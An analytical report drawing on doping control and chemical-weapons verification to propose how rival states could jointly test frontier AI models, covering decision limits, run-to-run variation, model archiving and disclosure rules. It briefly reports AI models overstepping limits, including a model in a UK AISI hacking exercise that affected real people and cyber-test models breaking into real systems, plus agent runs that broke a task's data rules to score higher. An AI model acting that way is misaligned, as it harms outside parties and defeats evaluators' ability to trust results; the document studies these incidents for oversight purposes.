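### The Peter Bol case

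Peter Bol, an Australian 800-metre runner, gave a urine sample on 11 October 2022. According to Athletics Australia's *Bol returns an Adverse Analytical Finding for rEPO*, he learned on 10 January 2023 that the laboratory had found synthetic erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that increases the number of red blood cells. Athletics Australia suspended him the same day. Sports Integrity Initiative's *The trouble with Ostarine* (2023) reports that on 14 February Athletics Australia announced that the result from his B sample was "atypical".

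Sport Integrity Australia's *Statement on the Peter Bol matter* explained that an atypical finding is neither positive nor negative and requires further investigation. Bol's suspension ended because the B result did not confirm the A result, but the investigation continued for months.

Identifying synthetic EPO depends partly on judgement because the body also produces EPO. The laboratory separates the molecules into dark bands, and experts judge from the bands' shape and position whether any of the EPO is synthetic. A laboratory needs a second opinion from a member of WADA's EPO group before reporting an adverse or atypical finding, so an outside expert had already reviewed Bol's A result. *Peter Bol and the case of the atypical test*, published by New Zealand's anti-doping agency, the Sport Integrity Commission, points out that WADA's procedure has more routes to a positive EPO result than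 to a negative one.

Bol's lawyers, Global Sports Advocates (2023), argued that the laboratory had mistaken a large amount of natural EPO for synthetic EPO. More EPO makes the bands broader and darker, so they can cross the line that experts use to separate natural from synthetic. Sport Integrity Australia then sent the samples to a different accredited laboratory and a different expert. Opinions still varied, but the A sample was finally reported as negative and the agency dropped the case. WADA agreed to review its EPO procedure.

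The B sample ended Bol's suspension after five weeks, but it didn't settle whether he had doped. The experts disagreed about how to read an image, not about whose urine it was, and repeating the chemistry couldn't resolve that disagreement. AI evaluators have a similar problem whenever a person or another model has to judge an open-ended answer.

### Splitting samples among countries

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the international ban on these weapons, deals with dishonest laboratories more directly. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse any sample that leaves the inspected site. Each does so regardless of what the others find, so the second analysis can also catch a false negative.

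The inspected country's representatives normally take the sample while inspectors watch. The country can keep a portion and be present for any on-site analysis. OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis* describes splitting a sample into eight portions: one for the inspected country, two for on-site analysis and five held back for other laboratories. The OPCW's Director-General chooses those laboratories, and the organisation doesn't disclose which ones worked on a case.

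OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries. The United States, Russia and China have two each, and Iran has one. Many of the laboratories belong to armed forces or defence ministries. Each must be accredited to ISO/IEC 17025 or an equivalent standard and have scored at least two As and a B in its last three proficiency tests. Four of the 29 were temporarily suspended in March 2026. Laboratories run by rival militaries therefore already take the same proficiency tests and accept the results.

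A case from Ukraine shows how the OPCW handles partial agreement. Ukraine reported that drones had dropped gas grenades on its positions in three incidents in October 2024. It gave the OPCW nine samples: four grenades, three soil samples and two vegetation samples. The OPCW's own laboratory split them while Ukrainian observers watched and sent one set to each of two designated laboratories, which worked independently. OPCW (2025) reported that all four grenades contained CS, a tear gas that countries may not use in warfare. The laboratories found nothing relevant in the two control samples, taken 5 and 20 metres away.

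In three of the samples, however, only one laboratory reported traces of explosives. The OPCW said so, and did not average the results or choose between them. A month later, OPCW (2025) corrected its account of one laboratory's finding in a soil sample, replacing a breakdown product of CS with CS itself. The laboratories' results did not show who had dropped the grenades, whether they agreed or not. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* points out that the report didn't identify anyone.

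The Convention requires two laboratories, but they can be in the same country. The US Senate approved the treaty in 1997 on the condition that no sample collected in the United States go abroad for analysis. In 2000, the State Department selected Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory as a second American laboratory so that both analyses could be done in the United States. A Russian or Chinese official would have good reason to trust two American laboratories less than one American and one foreign laboratory.

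We infer that rival states would do better to copy the OPCW's split samples than sport's B sample. Two institutes, at least one of them outside the developer's country, would test identical copies of the model at the same time. Neither would see the other's score until both had submitted their own. Their joint report would list what both found and what only one found. This arrangement is easy for open-weight models, but closed models would need something like the guarded computer room described earlier. The US Senate's condition suggests that it would be hard to persuade the US government to accept a foreign test of an American closed model.

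### Decision limits

Two honest laboratories can also disagree because every measurement has some error. If a laboratory reported every drug measurement just above the threshold, about half the athletes whose true level was exactly at the threshold would test positive. WADA therefore sets a decision limit above the threshold for most such drugs:

decision limit = threshold + 1.645 × u

Here u is the standard uncertainty, the typical size of the measurement error. If the errors follow a bell curve, a sample exactly at the threshold will measure above the decision limit only 5% of the time. The laboratory measures three portions of the A sample and compares their average with the decision limit. For the asthma drug salbutamol, the threshold has been 1,000 nanograms per millilitre and the decision limit 1,200.

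A danger threshold for AI could work in the same way, although no government has adopted this method. Suppose two countries agree that a model is dangerous if it can complete more than 20% of a certain kind of cyberattack task. An institute tests it on 200 tasks of that kind, chosen at random. The uncertainty comes from the luck of which tasks it chose and how the model did on them:

u = √(0.20 × 0.80 / 200) = 0.0283

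decision limit = 0.20 + 1.645 × 0.0283 = 0.2465, or about 24.7%

A model can't complete a fraction of a task, so it exceeds the limit only with 50 or more successes. A model with a true success rate of 20% has an exact binomial probability of 4.94% of reaching 50. A model with a true rate of 26%, which is over the agreed danger threshold, reaches 50 in 65.2% of tests, so the institute would miss it about one time in three.

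Requiring a second test to confirm the first makes false alarms very rare, but also lets more of the dangerous models through. The table compares this rule with some alternatives.

| When the institutes report a danger | Chance for a model truly at 20% | Chance for a model truly at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| One run exceeds the limit | 4.9% | 65.2% |
| Both of two runs exceed it, with new tasks | 0.24% | 42.6% |
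| Both of two runs exceed it, with the same tasks | about 2.3% | about 55% |
| Either of two runs exceeds it, with new tasks | 9.6% | 87.9% |
| Two runs with new tasks, pooled into one score out of 400 | about 4.8% | about 88.5% |

Sport's rule, in the second row, would catch less than half the time a model whose true success rate is 26%. It would be much better for two institutes to run 200 tasks each and pool the results, if they agreed to do so beforehand. With 400 tasks the limit falls to 23.3%, or 94 successes, so the institutes would catch more of the dangerous models without raising more false alarms. Pooling protects somewhat less against dishonesty, because one institute could invent enough successes or failures to move the total. The institutes should therefore publish both scores as well as the total.

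The limit in this example protects the developer, because a model that scores 23% avoids a finding even though its true ability is probably above 20%. Governments could add a lower limit at 15.3%, or 30 successes, and clear a model only if it scored at or below that limit. Scores between the two limits would count as inconclusive, like Bol's B sample, and would lead to a larger test. With 800 tasks, the margin on each side of 20% would shrink from 4.7 to 2.3 percentage points.

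### Why the second run needs new tasks

The figure of 0.24% is 4.94% multiplied by itself, which is correct only if the two runs are independent, and they aren't if both use the same tasks. The 200 tasks are a sample of all the possible tasks of that kind, and if they suit the model the first time, they will suit it the second time too. In the extreme case where the model always passes or always fails each task, a second run would give the same score, so a harmless model that exceeded the limit by luck would exceed it on every rerun.

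Real models fall between these extremes. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeatedly ran a version of Anthropic's Sonnet model on 87 tasks. About 78% of the variation in results came from differences between tasks, and the other 22% from differences between runs of the same task. The model completed 24 of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 12 every time.

If the cyberattack test had a similar split, two scores on the same tasks would have a correlation of 0.78. Under the bell-curve approximation, a model with a true score of 20% would exceed the limit in both runs about 2.3% of the time, nearly ten times as often as if the second run used new tasks. An official who assumed the runs were independent would give the second result far too much weight.

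The simplest solution is to write 400 tasks, shuffle them and seal them in two sets of 200. The countries could instead define the threshold as the model's success rate on one fixed set of 200 tasks. They could then legitimately reuse the tasks and measure that rate precisely through repeated runs. But the result would be less informative about cyberattacks in general, and a developer that obtained the tasks could train its model on them.

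### Why identical runs differ

Some variation in a language model's answers is deliberate. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and usually picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable option, so the same question should get the same answer each time, but in practice it often doesn't.

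The cause is rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If it kept three significant figures, adding 0.4 to 100 would give 100, and adding another 0.4 would still give 100. Adding the two small numbers first would give 0.8, and the total would round to 101. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change how the hardware adds up the numbers (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). An answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. A difference in the last digit is enough to change the model's choice when two options are almost equally probable (*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, 2026).

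*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the number and type of graphics chips could also change a model's answers. An American institute using NVIDIA chips and a Chinese one using Huawei chips should therefore expect some different answers from the same file. They would have to compare scores, with a margin of error, rather than individual answers.

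Engineers can remove this variation on a given set-up. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, got identical output from a small model 1,000 times by making the calculation independent of batch size. This added about 62% to the running time, and another team later reduced the overhead to about 34%. Identical output would help an inspector who wanted to rerun a developer's declared work. But identical reruns reveal no more about a model's ability than a single run does, because they all repeat the same chance result.

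Small differences matter most for agents, because one changed word can lead to a different plan. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at 500 software tasks, using three models with two kinds of agent software. They ran each set-up ten times. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the variation. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text.

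One of their agents solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. A danger threshold therefore has to specify the number of attempts. An attacker who can try repeatedly without being noticed needs to succeed only once, so the 52.9% figure would be more relevant to many cyberattacks.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied a single task in more depth, asking agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six combinations of agent software and model 52 times, using small versions of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek 4.1. Results typically varied more between identical runs of one combination than between the averages of the six combinations. When two combinations were compared using three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time.

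They also found that ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, had broken the task's rules about data. An institute that reran the test and kept the best result could be measuring cheating, so it needs to inspect the logs before comparing scores.

Some tests are more stable than this. *Jais 3* (2026) describes a family of Arabic-language models whose developers ran each benchmark three times. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point, and the larger variations tended to occur on small benchmarks of 100 to 200 questions. But an average can stay steady while the results on individual tasks change. When *AgentLens* (2026) ran GLM-5.1 five times, the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points out of 100, yet the model passed 16 of the 32 test scenarios in some runs and failed them in others. A government that needs to know whether a model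 can carry out a particular attack should therefore look at repeated attempts at that attack rather than the overall score.

### What joint tests have found

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to run each test item several times and report the uncertainty. Its members have also tested models together. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three published exercises: a pilot by the American, British and Singaporean institutes in November 2024, an exercise on languages and cyber security in February 2025, and one on agents in July 2025. The United States did not take part in the third, and the paper found no later exercise by the Network.

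These exercises were partly a way of dividing up the work. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports the language exercise's findings separately for nine languages, from Cantonese to Telugu. A difference between the Korean and French results could come from the model, the translation or the people marking the answers, so the nine sets of findings are not repeats of one measurement. The cyber part of the 2025 agent exercise was closer to a split sample, because three members ran the tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

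One finding from the agent exercise resembles the Bol case. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* reports that automated and human markers could reach different verdicts because they interpreted a task and its context differently. A second institute using the same automated marker would reproduce its mistakes.

Singapore and South Korea then designed a more informative test of whether agents leak confidential data. They agreed on the main features of the agent software and on the marking criteria, but each built its own test environment to find out whether this affected the results (Singapore AISI, 2026). If two separately built tests give the same result, the finding is less likely to come from a quirk in one of them. Rival countries could do the same, and neither would need to trust the other's code.

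UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the Network's members, meeting in San Diego in 2025, agreed that evaluations should in principle be repeatable and should include estimates of uncertainty. For cross-border tests, those estimates should include differences between institutes. CAISI's own two scores for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench were almost three percentage points apart, and institutes in different countries could easily differ by more.

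Suppose the typical difference between an institute's long-run score and the correct one is three percentage points, because of its prompts and software. The uncertainty in the cyberattack example then becomes

u = √(0.0283² + 0.03²) = 0.0412

and the decision limit rises to 26.8%. A model truly at 26% would now usually escape. Adding tasks wouldn't help much, since the limit would stay at 24.9% even with an unlimited number of them. The institutes would have to reduce the differences between themselves, and proficiency tests are a good way of measuring those differences.

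### How many cases does testing miss?

Retesting provides no information about cases that nobody thinks to recheck. Sport seems to have many such cases. About 1% of samples worldwide test positive in a typical year, but anonymous surveys suggest that many more athletes dope.

Researchers led by the psychologist Rolf Ulrich surveyed 2,167 athletes at the 2011 World Championships in Athletics and the 2011 Pan-Arab Games. They used a method that lets people admit to doping without exposing themselves. Each athlete privately thought of somebody's birthday, and the date determined whether they answered a harmless question or one about having knowingly doped in the past year. The researchers couldn't tell which question an athlete had answered, but they knew roughly how many athletes would get each one.

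To see how the arithmetic works, suppose two-thirds of athletes get the doping question and half of the others would answer yes to the harmless one. If d is the share who doped, then

share answering yes = ⅔ × d + ⅓ × ½

If 45.7% answer yes, d is 43.6%, which was the researchers' estimate for the World Championships. Their estimate for the Pan-Arab Games was 57.1%. Drug tests were positive in 0.5% of cases at the World Championships and 3.6% at the Pan-Arab Games.

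These estimates may be too high. A different anonymous method, used at the same two events, gave about 21% and 11%. The comparison with drug tests is also imperfect, because the surveys covered a whole year and many drugs leave the body within days or weeks. But even the lower estimates are several times the rate of positive tests, so the tests evidently missed most of the athletes who had doped during the year.

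Retests of stored samples provide more direct evidence. By July 2016, the International Olympic Committee had retested 1,243 samples from the 2008 and 2012 Summer Games, and 98 athletes had tested positive. By then, laboratories had learned to detect breakdown products that some steroids leave in the body for weeks. Retests of the London 2012 samples eventually revealed 73 anti-doping violations and led to the loss of 31 medals. The Committee had chosen many of the samples because it suspected doping, so 98 out of 1,243 is not an estimate of how common doping was.

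WADA lets anti-doping organisations retest a negative sample as often as they like while it lasts. The laboratory uses the latest methods, but in principle looks only for drugs that were banned when the athlete gave the sample. If it can't use the A sample, it splits the B sample in two, in front of an independent witness, and treats the halves as new A and B samples.

### Keeping models for retesting

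The AI counterpart, again inferred from sport, would be to keep a copy of every tested model and retest it as elicitation improves. The stored weights don't change, but evaluators get better at bringing out the model's skills. Better agent software, more attempts or a cleverer prompt can raise a harmless-looking score to a worrying level. As in sport, the retest should use the threshold that applied at the time of the first test, or developers could never know what they had to comply with.

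Testing doesn't use up a stored model, as it does a urine sample. An evaluator can also retest the model on new tasks, because its training data can't include questions written after it was stored.

A late result can still be useful after a developer has withdrawn the model. It may warn governments about other models built from the same weights, and it helps them judge the original tester. To estimate how often a tester misses dangers, the countries should retest a random sample of the models that tested negative. If they retested only suspicious models, their estimate would have the same problem as the Olympic figures. There are few enough frontier models that they might retest all of them.

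The evaluators would also have to store the rest of the tested set-up, because a newer chip or program might change the score. The developer may find it inconvenient to keep old software working, but storage is cheap. Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

The main drawback of archiving models is the risk of theft. An athlete's stolen urine sample is of little use to a thief, but anyone who steals a model's weights and has enough computers can run the model without its safeguards. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A single archive of many companies' models would be a prime target for spies. Open-weight models don't raise this problem, since anyone can already download them.

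For a closed model, the developer could keep the copy itself and publish only a hash. Outsiders could then tell if the developer had altered the copy, but they couldn't recover it if the developer deleted it. Alternatively, an institute abroad could hold an encrypted copy, with the key split between the developer, the rival government and a neutral body. If opening the copy required all three parts, the developer could block a retest by refusing or by losing its part. If any two were enough, the other two parties could open it without the developer. Developers would probably accept only a key that requires all three parts, so the countries would need to agree in advance how to treat a refusal.

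Storing the copies for two or three years might be enough to benefit from better elicitation without guarding obsolete models indefinitely. Anti-doping organisations can use athletes' samples for up to ten years, but the copies need not be kept that long because a stolen model loses value quickly. Open-weight models were recently six to seven months behind the best closed models at cyberattacks. If progress slowed, a stolen model would stay valuable for longer, and the countries would have to reconsider the storage period.

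## Who decides what happens after a worrying result?

When a tester finds that a model exceeds an agreed danger threshold, somebody has to decide whether the result stands and what to do about the model. In sport, the anti-doping organisation that ordered the test usually decides, and it must follow rules on whom to inform and when. AI developers usually make these decisions themselves, and no international rule requires them to explain what they decide.

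### From the laboratory's report to a hearing

WADA's *International Standard for Results Management*, in the version that applies from January 2027, covers every step between the laboratory's report and the final decision. The organisation handling the case first checks for a simple reason to stop the case. The athlete may have medical permission to use the drug or may have taken it in a permitted way, such as through an inhaler, or the people who collected or analysed the sample may have caused the finding by breaking a rule.

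If none of these applies, the organisation must notify the athlete within 21 days of receiving the finding. The notice explains the possible penalties and the athlete's rights, which include seeing the laboratory's documents, requesting the B analysis and offering an explanation. An athlete who admits the violation and accepts the penalty can usually have the ban cut by a quarter.

The organisation must send the same notice, at the same time, to the athlete's national agency, the international federation, WADA and any other body that could appeal, so they should all learn of the case before it is over. WADA can approve a delay, for example to protect a confidential investigation. A late notice doesn't cancel the finding, which is sensible, because otherwise an agency could protect an athlete by missing the deadline. During drafting, Canada's anti-doping agency, CCES (2025), asked whether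 the proposed 20 days would be enough when a case needed more tests or investigation, and the final text allows 21.

For many drugs, the organisation must suspend the athlete as soon as it sends the notice. The main exceptions are drugs that athletes often take for reasons unrelated to performance. The athlete can ask to have the suspension lifted by showing that the case is likely to end without a ban. Here, "likely" means somewhat less than an even chance but much more than a mere possibility.

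If the athlete's explanation doesn't satisfy the organisation, it issues a charge. The athlete has up to 20 days to accept the penalty or ask for a hearing, and the organisation can treat silence as acceptance. An independent person chooses one or three panel members from a standing pool. People who investigated the case can't sit on the panel, and neither can officials who run sport or anti-doping for the athlete's government. WADA expects the first decision within six months of the notice.

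The standard also includes rules meant to stop organisations from protecting their own athletes. An organisation may not delegate any part of a case to a body with a conflict of interest, and may never delegate it to a national sports federation. An organisation that drops a case must give its reasons to everyone who could appeal. But a national agency can still handle cases against its own country's athletes, even though this is an obvious conflict of interest.

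### The 23 Chinese swimmers

In 2021, China's anti-doping agency, CHINADA, cleared 23 swimmers who had tested positive for trimetazidine, a banned heart drug, at a national competition in Shijiazhuang at the start of January. They made up more than half of the 39 swimmers tested, and 28 of their roughly 60 samples were positive. The most detailed account is *Investigation Report* (Cottier, 2024), by a Swiss prosecutor whom WADA hired to review its own part in the case.

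CHINADA concluded that the swimmers had unknowingly eaten contaminated food at their hotel. They came from seven clubs in different provinces, and the amounts of trimetazidine were tiny, at most 1.7 nanograms per millilitre of urine. Chinese public authorities took 910 samples at the hotel and found traces of the drug on carts that held seasoning containers, in a kitchen drain and in a ventilation hood. CHINADA also interviewed 12 swimmers, sent a questionnaire to all 39 and gave the drug to volunteers to see how their bodies got rid of it.

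The main weakness was that nobody found the source. The investigators found no hotel employee who took the drug, and the nearest factory making it was over 200 km away. They apparently found no trace in the food or inside the seasoning containers, although by then more than two months had passed and staff had refilled the containers.

CHINADA told WADA about the positive tests on 16 March, the day after it received them. On 31 May it sent WADA a draft decision and invited comments, but WADA didn't reply. The final decision arrived on 15 June, about five weeks before the Tokyo Olympics, and WADA had until 4 August to appeal.

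WADA's science director, Olivier Rabin, got data from the drug's manufacturer and estimated that each swimmer would have had to swallow a few micrograms. He thought that was a lot for accidental contamination, and a colleague found the hotel theory hard to believe. But an outside lawyer advised WADA that an appeal would probably fail. WADA closed the case on 31 July because it had no solid evidence against contamination. The international swimming federation had filed an appeal to meet its own deadline, but withdrew it after its scientific adviser also judged contamination more likely.

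At least two of the 23 won gold medals in Tokyo, according to Swimming World's *WADA-Appointed Independent Prosecutor Exonerates WADA in Chinese Doping Case*. The public learned about the positive tests only in April 2024, from news reports.

### What the Cottier review found

WADA asked Cottier whether it had shown bias towards China and whether its decision not to appeal was reasonable. WADA's *Investigation report in relation to 28 positive tests for Trimetazidine* emphasises that he found no bias and thought the decision reasonable. But Pierre Ducret, a lawyer Cottier consulted, was highly critical of CHINADA for never formally notifying the swimmers, which he considered a fundamental violation of the rules. As a result, there were no provisional suspensions or hearings, and the swimmers kept their results. The swimmers did know something, since the questionnaires mentioned a "doping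 incident".

Ducret also questioned why CHINADA had gathered evidence in the swimmers' favour when the rules put the burden of proof on the swimmers. That burden may matter more than anything else in the case. Xavier Declèves, the pharmacologist whom Cottier consulted, thought contamination at the hotel could explain the results, but they were also compatible with effective doses that the swimmers had stopped taking 5 to 11 days before the competition. When the evidence fits both explanations, the side with the burden of proof loses. WADA's staff instead spent much of July asking whether they could disprove contamination, which could have led them to their decision without any corruption or favouritism.

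WADA also kept poor records. Cottier had to reconstruct its work from overlapping email chains, and he found no minutes and no formal document explaining the decision. He considered sending the samples still stored in Beijing to a laboratory abroad, but decided against it because nobody had alleged falsification. A second analysis couldn't have explained how the drug got into the swimmers, but it would have been an easy way to reassure people who distrusted a Chinese laboratory's results on Chinese athletes.

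The US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) rejected the review. Its chief executive, Travis Tygart, complained that WADA's management "did nothing about" China's failure to follow the rules, according to ABC News' *Lawyer says Chinese doping case handled 'reasonably'*. In *Statement from USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart on WADA's Full Cottier Report*, he also called for a new investigation in which neutral outsiders would choose both the investigator and the questions.

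USADA also objected to Declèves's argument that the shared hotel supported contamination. Almost every swimmer at the competition stayed there except those from the local club, and USADA added that athletes who stay together may also dope together. This is a good objection, because the shared hotel fits either explanation. The swimmers who tested positive came from different clubs and provinces, which is better evidence for contamination, though it doesn't exclude an organised doping programme.

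WADA replied that the review had cleared it of bias and confirmed that its decision was reasonable. It also agreed to set up a working group on the rules. The dispute continued, and the US government later withheld its dues to WADA.

### The independent review expert

WADA's *Working Group on the Cottier Report Implementation* (2024) describes the working group's proposal for a new role, the independent review expert, in cases like this one. From 2027, an organisation that wants to close a case outside the normal procedure must first ask such an expert for an opinion. The rules are in Article 7.8 of the World Anti-Doping Code and Article 5.5 of the results management standard. WADA intends them for rare cases in which most people would find the normal procedure unconscionable, such as when a group of athletes probably all swallowed the same contaminated product.

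The organisation must still notify the athletes and impose any compulsory suspension. It then sends the expert its full file in English and copies the request to WADA and everyone else who could appeal. The expert can order further investigation and normally gives a written opinion within 20 days of receiving the full file, without a hearing. The organisation makes the decision, but it must send the opinion to everyone who can appeal, and they can go straight to CAS.

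Under these rules, CHINADA would have had to notify the swimmers by 5 April 2021. It would also have had to suspend them, because suspension is compulsory for the class of drugs that includes trimetazidine. The swimmers might have got the suspensions lifted before Tokyo by citing the hotel evidence. But WADA and the swimming federation would have received an outsider's opinion as well as CHINADA's account.

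Under the new rules, the national agency collects the evidence, writes the file, decides whether to ask for special treatment and can ignore the expert's answer. The expert could have asked for more hotel samples, but Chinese officials would probably have collected them. An agency that bypasses or ignores the expert may have to pay the other side's legal costs and face compliance proceedings, but only if somebody appeals and CAS finds a doping violation. In 2021, neither WADA nor the federation appealed.

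Closed cases also remain hard to revisit. WADA's *2027 Code & IS Update Process*, which summarises an earlier draft, says the drafters left out a rule on reopening final decisions, partly because case law already allowed this and partly because the organisations they consulted didn't agree.

### Who holds these powers in AI?

Applying the same stages to AI is an inference from sport, but it helps to show where the power lies.

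| Stage | Sport | AI today |
|---|---|---|
| First review | Anti-doping organisation | The tester |
| Notice | Anti-doping organisation, within 21 days | The tester or developer, with no common deadline |
| Explanation | The athlete has a right to give one | The developer can publish one whenever it likes |
| Temporary restriction | Compulsory for many drugs | The developer, though the European Commission can restrict a model in the EU |
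| Charge and hearing | Anti-doping organisation, then an independent panel | No international equivalent |
| Dropping a case | Anti-doping organisation, with reasons | The developer or tester, with no common duty to give reasons |
| Publication | Anti-doping organisation | A government institute for its own tests; a private evaluator within the limits of its contract |

Developers can therefore decide the consequences of their own worrying results, roughly as if an athlete could set the length of their own ban. Z.ai, for example, chose by itself how long to delay GLM-5.3.

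Government institutes have more control over what they publish. UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. UK AISI reported this on 4 August 2026. Anthropic's reply, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), came out 80 days later, alongside a further report from the institute.

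A British institute could thus publish an embarrassing finding about an American company, although the two countries are close allies. UK AISI's own set-up also contributed to what happened, and the institute no longer leaves internet access on by default. In such a case, neither the developer nor the tester should be the only judge of what went wrong.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Private evaluators need access that developers can refuse, so their contracts matter. The clearest examples come from METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models.

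In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. To its credit, it removed nothing, even though METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". But when a company can veto reviews, the public sees only the ones it allows.

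METR published two more documents on 5 November, under different terms. Anthropic could redact information that wasn't already public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

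In the second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, because of what it expected from future models.

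According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. Readers of the public version could not tell from it that the result was so close to two. A developer reporting a score near a threshold should have to give the number and its margin of error.

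Redaction may have been justified here, since details of how to speed up AI research could be dangerous as well as valuable. But a sceptical official in Beijing would have to trust an American company about what it needed to remove and an American nonprofit about what the missing evidence showed. METR (2026) handled this a little better in an earlier review, by reading five passages that Anthropic had removed from a public report and assessing the company's reasons, trade secrets and public safety. For a test between rival states, each side could name someone to review redactions in this way.

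Companies can also influence the record by withdrawing from an assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the report, but they could redact information and could drop out without METR announcing it. Those terms are a reasonable way to persuade companies to join a pilot, but in a permanent system they would let a company keep a worrying result off the record by withdrawing after seeing it.

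Anthropic has since started giving METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that outsiders can see sensitive evidence and publish conclusions when the company can't publish that evidence itself. Outside access can also improve a developer's own checks. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of cyber tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while assembling material for METR, staff found records they had missed, which contained a fourth break-in.

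### Why AI is harder than sport

An AI finding can be dangerous in itself, unlike a positive drug test, which gives other athletes little that they could use to cheat. If a tester publishes the prompt that got a model to help with a weapon, anyone can copy it. The tester should tell the developer first and leave the prompt out of the public report, much as security researchers give software companies time to fix a flaw.

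Telling both governments at the same time that a closed model can break into a certain kind of system alerts a rival to a possible weapon, and perhaps to what is worth stealing. But if the developer's government hears first, it can pressure the tester, classify the result or prepare a convenient explanation. The best compromise is probably to tell both governments at once that a finding exists, but restrict who can see the details.

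National pride also complicates the response to a worrying result. Governments care about their countries' swimmers, but they may see a leading domestic AI company as part of their defence, and so might treat even a correct finding against it as a hostile act.

Suspending a widely used model is also harder than suspending a swimmer, because it could disrupt thousands of businesses. A developer can take smaller steps with a closed model, such as adding filters, limiting a dangerous capability to approved customers or delaying the next version, but it can do very little once it has published the weights. A 21-day notice period would not have helped with Kimi K3, because its weights were due to be released four days after its test results.

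Finally, a developer with a dangerous model may not have broken any rule. An athlete's positive test is normally a violation, but a model can become good at hacking simply because it is good at programming. A hearing should therefore focus on what to do with the model, and consider guilt only if the developer cheated on the test or ignored a restriction. Developers might cooperate more readily if a worrying result didn't automatically count as an offence.

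### Who should see the evidence?

Kalkar and colleagues propose tiered disclosure, which means giving different readers different amounts of detail. They were writing about American verifiers. Between rival states, the tiers might look like this:

| Reader | What the reader receives |
|---|---|
| The public | The model's name and hash, the kind of test, the testers, whether the score exceeded the limit, the outcome, and a list of what is missing and why |
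| Both governments and a neutral office | The exact score, margin of error, amount of elicitation, the developer's reply and any restrictions |
| A few experts chosen by each side | The tasks, full logs and methods of getting round safeguards, which they read in a guarded room and can't copy |

The experts would then tell their governments whether the evidence supports the conclusion. This would give each side a reader it trusts, which China doesn't have under the arrangement between METR and Anthropic. However, an expert could remember a dangerous method and pass it on. In the worst cases, such as a new route to a biological weapon, even this group may have to work from only part of the evidence.

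Tiers work better if every report has to contain the same information. *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2025), a standard for how developers report tests of chemical and biological dangers, is a starting point. It aims to give outsiders enough detail to judge how rigorous a test was, and it includes a three-page template. Missing information is much easier to notice on a form like this than in an essay. A cross-border version would need extra entries for the hash, the location of the test and the name of anybody who redacted something.

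### A minimum set of rules

The rules below are adapted from sport and from the cases above, and the deadlines are a rough judgement. The rules assume that two institutes, at least one outside the developer's country, have tested the model and that their pooled score exceeds the decision limit. A small neutral office in a third country manages the case.

1. **Notice, within two days.** The testers send the same short notice to the developer, both governments and the neutral office. It gives the hash, the kind of test and the score. The office can hold back dangerous details, but it can't hide the finding from one government while telling the other.
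2. **Temporary restriction, from the notice.** The developer doesn't publish weights that are still private or give more customers access to the tested skill until there is a decision.
3. **Reply, within ten days.** The developer can see the testers' logs, with the secret questions removed if necessary, and can point out errors. Any public report on the finding must include its reply, apart from dangerous details.
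4. **Decision, within 30 days.** The office appoints a panel of three. Nobody who works for the developer, the testers or either government can sit on it.
5. **Reasons.** A panel that drops a case sends written reasons to everyone who received the notice. It must say whether the evidence shows that the model is safe or merely fails to show that it is dangerous.
6. **Publication, within 45 days.** The office publishes the outcome, even if the panel dropped the case. It states who redacted what kind of information, why, and whether the conclusion depends on it.

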